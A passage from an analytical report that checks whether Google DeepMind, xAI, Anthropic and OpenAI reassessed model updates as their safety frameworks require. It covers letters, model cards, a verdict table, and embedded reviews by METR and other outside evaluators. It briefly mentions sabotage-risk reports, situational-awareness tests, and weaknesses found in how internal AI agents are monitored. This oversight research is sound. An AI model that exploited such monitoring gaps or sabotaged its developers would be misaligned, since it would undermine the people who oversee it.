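On 29 August a group of 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The activist group PauseAI UK organised it and now lists 63 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, and makes three demands:

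- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that tested the model, and say when they did so.

According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. It told TIME that other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that the institute received the model only after the March release.

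The complaint about disclosure is the strongest of the three. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in testing. Its 28 April card mentioned outside testers but didn't name them, and Google had earlier not answered journalists who asked about the institute. The testers were named only after five months and a letter from parliament.

The case is weaker on testing before deployment. The pledge calls for independent evaluators only "as appropriate", a phrase the letter quotes, so giving the institute late access doesn't clearly break it. The Seoul text also sets no date for publishing results, which is presumably why the letter's signatories asked for a timetable. They were wrong that the first card took a month to appear; it took 22 days.

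PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. Other developers had been as slow. OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool also came 22 days after release.

None of this shows that Google skipped a reassessment, because the letter is about what Google published and when. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, published less than four weeks later, removed one ambiguity about testing by tying the risk assessment of a new frontier model to its "first external deployment", a phrase that would be hard to read as excluding a release to hundreds of millions of users.

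### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a separate safety report, which was much more detailed than the first Gemini 2.5 model card. In the report, Google DeepMind repeats the rule on material changes from version 3.0 of its safety framework and applies it to two checkpoints of Gemini 3 Pro, not to a point release.

Google staff had run the full set of weapons tests on an earlier checkpoint, and outside testers had also used an earlier one. Google then compared the checkpoint its staff had tested with the final model on general benchmarks and concluded that the final model "did not present a material capability change". As a precaution, staff ran a few more weapons tests on the final model and found no reason to repeat the rest. Google handled this better than OpenAI handled o1, because it disclosed the mismatch at launch and described a check.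 But it published no scores for the two checkpoints, so readers cannot verify its conclusion.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, apparently from the same set on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4. It was over the alert threshold, but it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer, harder set from start to finish, and Google judged it below the critical level.

The weapons result is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on laboratory biology questions but did not reach the alert threshold, which Deep Think had crossed. Google says it recalibrated its thresholds in version 3.0 to reflect real-world harm. The change may be an improvement, but a reader who sees only "alert threshold not reached" could think the newer model was less capable.

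Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro and published its card on 19 February 2026, three months after the original's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "full evaluation" under the framework, with a conclusion for each of five areas:

- **Weapons:** The model gave accurate and usable information, but not enough at the critical stages to reach the threshold.
- **Cybersecurity:** It was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and over the alert threshold, but below the critical level.
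- **Manipulation:** It changed people's beliefs more effectively than material made without AI, by the same margin as Gemini 3 Pro.
- **Machine-learning research:** Its average score was 1.27, where 1 is a good human solution. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04.
- **Misalignment:** It succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others.

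Google does not report the material-change test for this release. It writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" its predecessor on a range of benchmarks, which seems to meet the condition, but it doesn't draw that conclusion. It says that it tests models on a fixed schedule and after a significant jump in capability, which sounds more like version 2.0 of the framework than version 3.0. It doesn't say whether the schedule or a jump in capability prompted this evaluation.

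The omission matters little here because the full evaluation took place. It would matter for an update without a full evaluation, because readers could not tell whether Google had applied the test and found no material change or had not applied it.

thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the framework results were only a quick summary. Cybersecurity is where this hurts most. The model was already over the alert threshold there and had improved again, yet Google gives no score. It does add that the model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode once staff allowed for the cost of the extra computation, and no better even with a great deal of it. That is surprising, because longer thinking usually helps models with hacking, and without figures nobody outside can look into it.

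Google's later updates came faster. It lists model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, and the last three are dated within just over six weeks of each other. Version 3.1 of the framework applies to all of them. A July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's safety page links to a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that the company had not yet published any safety report for it. At least four weeks had passed by then, longer than Google had taken over its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

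The release can't be graded without a document. METR compared frameworks and found no rule at xAI on when to test, so a critic can't show that xAI missed a required test either. xAI may have published a card later.

The gap also affects later updates. Anthropic could compare Opus 4.1's scores with Opus 4's because it had published the earlier ones. An update to Grok 4 in those weeks would have had no public baseline, so even well-documented new results would not have shown how much the model had changed.

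### Verdicts

For Claude Opus 4.8, "required" means the published analysis that version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework calls for. For the Gemini 2.5 releases, it means what Google said it intended to do, because version 2.0 of Google's framework made no firmer promise.

| Release | Framework in force | Verdict | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not required on public evidence | 75 days since Opus 4 and an estimated gain well below 4x; Anthropic published voluntary tests |
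| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Not required on public evidence | Anthropic's finding that the model does not go beyond Mythos Preview; it also ran new tests in all three areas |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Required and shown | Results in all four areas, published 34 days after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Not required on public evidence, except in cybersecurity | Mixed benchmark scores; Google reran some cybersecurity tests after the earlier alert |
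| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Cannot be told | A five-point gain on Epoch AI's index, but no definition of "exceptional" |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Required and shown | A full safety report, although some results came from an earlier checkpoint |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Required and shown | Google's own account of a significant gain, and conclusions in all five areas |
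| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Cannot be told | No safety report by 29 August 2025, and no known rule on when to test |

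## What watchdogs and reviewers with inside access can confirm

The verdict on several OpenAI, Google and xAI releases is "cannot be told" because the deciding facts are in the companies' unpublished records. Watchdog groups grade what developers publish, and published material rarely settles these cases. Since 2025, a few outside reviewers have been able to read unpublished records, but the companies limit what the reviewers can disclose.

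### Scorecards and trackers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, regularly grades the leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for summer 2026 assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows the overall grade and the three domains most relevant to reassessment.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Safety frameworks (4) | Information sharing (10) |
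|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |

The index grades companies rather than individual releases, and none of its six domains is specifically about model updates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, but a company's record can vary greatly between releases. For example, OpenAI published no severe-risk results for GPT-4.1 but published separate tests of each threshold for GPT-6.2. A reviewer can use the grade as background on a company's habits, but not as evidence about a particular update.

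The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This makes compliance scores harder to interpret, because a company that promises fewer reassessments has fewer chances to miss one. The index partly corrects for this by grading the frameworks themselves.

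The Midas Project, which brought the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex, tracks changes to companies' published safety policies. Its records can help a reviewer find the rule in force on a release date, but a policy's wording doesn't show that staff ran a test. AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers against a list of desirable safety practices, using mainly public information. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard is more useful for updates because it grades how well companies disclose changes to deployed models.

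All these methods have trouble distinguishing a missing document from a missing assessment. If two developers publish nothing about an update, they get the same mark even if one reran every test and the other ran none. The mark is a fair measure of transparency, but not of testing. Companies could answer a questionnaire about their testing, but their answers would be unverified without supporting records.

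### Anthropic's annual compliance review

Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its safety framework. This review could directly address whether Anthropic reassessed model updates as the framework requires. Anthropic made a similar promise under version 2 of the framework, which took effect in October 2024, so about two reviews should have been due by the end of 2026.

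None of the reviews Anthropic promised appears to be public. Anthropic's log of news about the policy doesn't mention one in its entries up to 26 May 2026. The only published finding about the timing of Anthropic's assessments is therefore still its own admission in 2024 that one round finished three days late. However, Anthropic promised to commission the reviews but not to publish them, so they may have taken place without appearing in the log.

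Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under version 2, a reviewer could still check many things, including whether staff had compared a model with the right baseline and whether six months had passed. Under version 3.4, a reviewer could confirm that Risk Reports came out on time and that Anthropic published an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significantly greater risks. The review would not cover questions of substance, which arguably include whether Anthropic was right not to make such a determination about a model.

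Anthropic's employees provide another check because they can report suspected breaches anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees must be able to read the complete Risk Report. An employee who knew that colleagues had skipped a test could report it internally, but Anthropic has not promised to tell the public if it confirms a breach.

### METR's earlier reviews

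More is public about outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a report on Claude Opus 4 and its point release, Opus 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. Setting such a scope in advance is a sensible way to handle small updates, but someone still has to check whether each later model falls within it. METR saw the unredacted draft, so it was better placed than the public to judge Anthropic's argument.

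In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

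METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field were better evidence than the report. If it had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed. A developer can therefore carry out and publish a required assessment without showing that its conclusion is sound. The "required and shown" verdict means only that the tests and conclusions are public, whatever their quality.

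Anthropic must obtain this kind of external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research, and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers comment on the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and recommend ways to reduce risk. Their role under the policy does not specifically include checking whether Anthropic assessed each update on time.

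### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

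Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can instead read the private material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

The METR team's role appears to include checking reassessments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let embedded evaluators "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A promise to analyse a significantly more capable model is such a commitment. But the pledge does not set a schedule for checking updates or require METR to publish its findings on each one.

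Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The embedded evaluators also lack the legal powers of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

The objection about authority is the strongest of the three. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could drop a check of reassessment records in the same way. But METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the check is missing.

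The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR reported that one member of its assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But METR took no payment for the assessment and has now publicly criticised two of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

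### What METR found in November

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing ran from 12 August, two months before the access announcement, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

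METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI helping with research, though it was much less certain of that figure.

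METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

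METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could not have found out how close the estimate was to two.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, when it disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected doublings.

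### Triggers that depend on the developer's judgement

The factor of 2 is part of a capability threshold, not a reassessment trigger, but METR's comparison is still relevant to the vaguer triggers. Although the estimate of 1.97 is below 2, its uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, so no one can say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 2. The public wording was defensible as a description of the central estimate, but it hid how uncertain the judgement was.

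Triggers without a figure, such as "significantly more capable", leave a developer even more freedom. If staff disagree about a borderline update and management decides that the gain is not significant, the developer may have no duty to publish anything, so outsiders would not see the decision or the disagreement.

Inside access can show how the developer reached its judgement, but it doesn't guarantee a precise measurement. METR had months of internal data, and its alternative analyses still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. A reviewer in a similar position might be unable to tell whether an update was significant, but could still report that the company's private estimate was close to the threshold, or that staff never made one.

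Faster progress also changes which trigger an update reaches first. At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of 9x a year, a 4x gain in effective compute takes 7.6 months, so the old six-month limit would have come first. If effective compute grows 1.3 to 3 times as fast, in line with METR's range, the same gain takes 2.5 to 5.8 months, and the 4x trigger would come first. Removing the 4x trigger therefore matters more at the faster pace, because a calendar rule alone would allow larger gains between assessments.

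Outside reviews may also arrive too late to affect an update. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's "July 15th models" on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By comparison, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 only 75 days after Opus 4. A review that slow can still correct the record, but users may already have moved to the next version.

### How redactions limit the findings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

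The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for information about training methods, but much weaker for most of the facts needed to check a reassessment. A competitor gains little from learning that staff tested a model on 3 May or that an executive approved its release a week later.

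### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Whether any of them can check reassessments depends on those scopes, because an assessor could do valuable work without seeing the relevant records. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpreting what happens inside a model, which does not require knowing when OpenAI's staff last ran a biology test. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier exercise, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how it monitored its internal AI agents. That exercise did not cover whether OpenAI had retested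 its model updates.

An embedded assessor would be well placed to examine how OpenAI decides which incremental updates its framework covers. The assessor would need a list of all updates, including those staff never sent to the Safety Advisory Group, because staff may have wrongly treated some of those as minor.

The right to request delays also matters, because a finding about one model could easily come out after its successor. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

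### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, may bring in more reviewers. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

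Until those standards are out, it is unclear whether the auditors will have to check reassessments, though such checks would fit well in an audit of internal controls. An auditor could choose ten updates at random and ask for the record of how the company decided whether each needed testing. This takes less technical expertise than testing the models, and it could reveal that the company never made that decision for an update, even if nobody outside had noticed the update.

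The standards would need to define an update broadly enough to include unannounced ones. If companies listed only named releases, the auditor could miss changes made under an existing name, such as the GPT-4o updates of 2024 and 2025.

### The records that would settle a dispute

A reviewer with inside access could resolve most disputed cases with five records:

| Record | What it would establish | What the reviewer should check |
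|---|---|---|
| The preliminary assessment, or a note explaining why staff did not do one | Whether anyone applied the trigger before release | The date and the framework version |
| The effective-compute estimate, or the capability comparison used instead | Whether the update crossed the trigger | The baseline model, the choice of tests and the margin of error |
| Test logs | Whether staff ran the tests, and when they finished | Start and end dates, the areas covered and any failed runs |
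| The checkpoint's identity | Whether the results apply to the model that customers received | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights, compared with the version in service |
| The sign-off | Who accepted the conclusion, and on what evidence | The date, the material the decision-makers saw and any objections |

The records need to date from the time of the decision. A note written after critics complain shows how the company defends the release, but not whether anyone considered the reassessment trigger beforehand.

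Reviewers with inside access would need different records for each case. For GPT-4.1, test logs from before 14 April 2025 would show whether OpenAI carried out the reassessment its beta framework required. For the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewers would most need to know which checkpoint was tested, because Google reported its finding under a model name shared by three versions. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's own estimate of the gain could replace the rough public figure of 1.4x.

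The fingerprint comparison may not be conclusive. If the tested checkpoint differs from the released one, as it did for o1, the reviewer has to find out what changed and whether staff repeated any tests.

The effective-compute estimate is the record a developer is most likely to want redacted, since estimates of algorithmic progress were among the material METR could not publish. The reviewer could omit the figure and state only whether it was above or below the trigger, how the margin compared with the uncertainty, and whether staff calculated it before the release.
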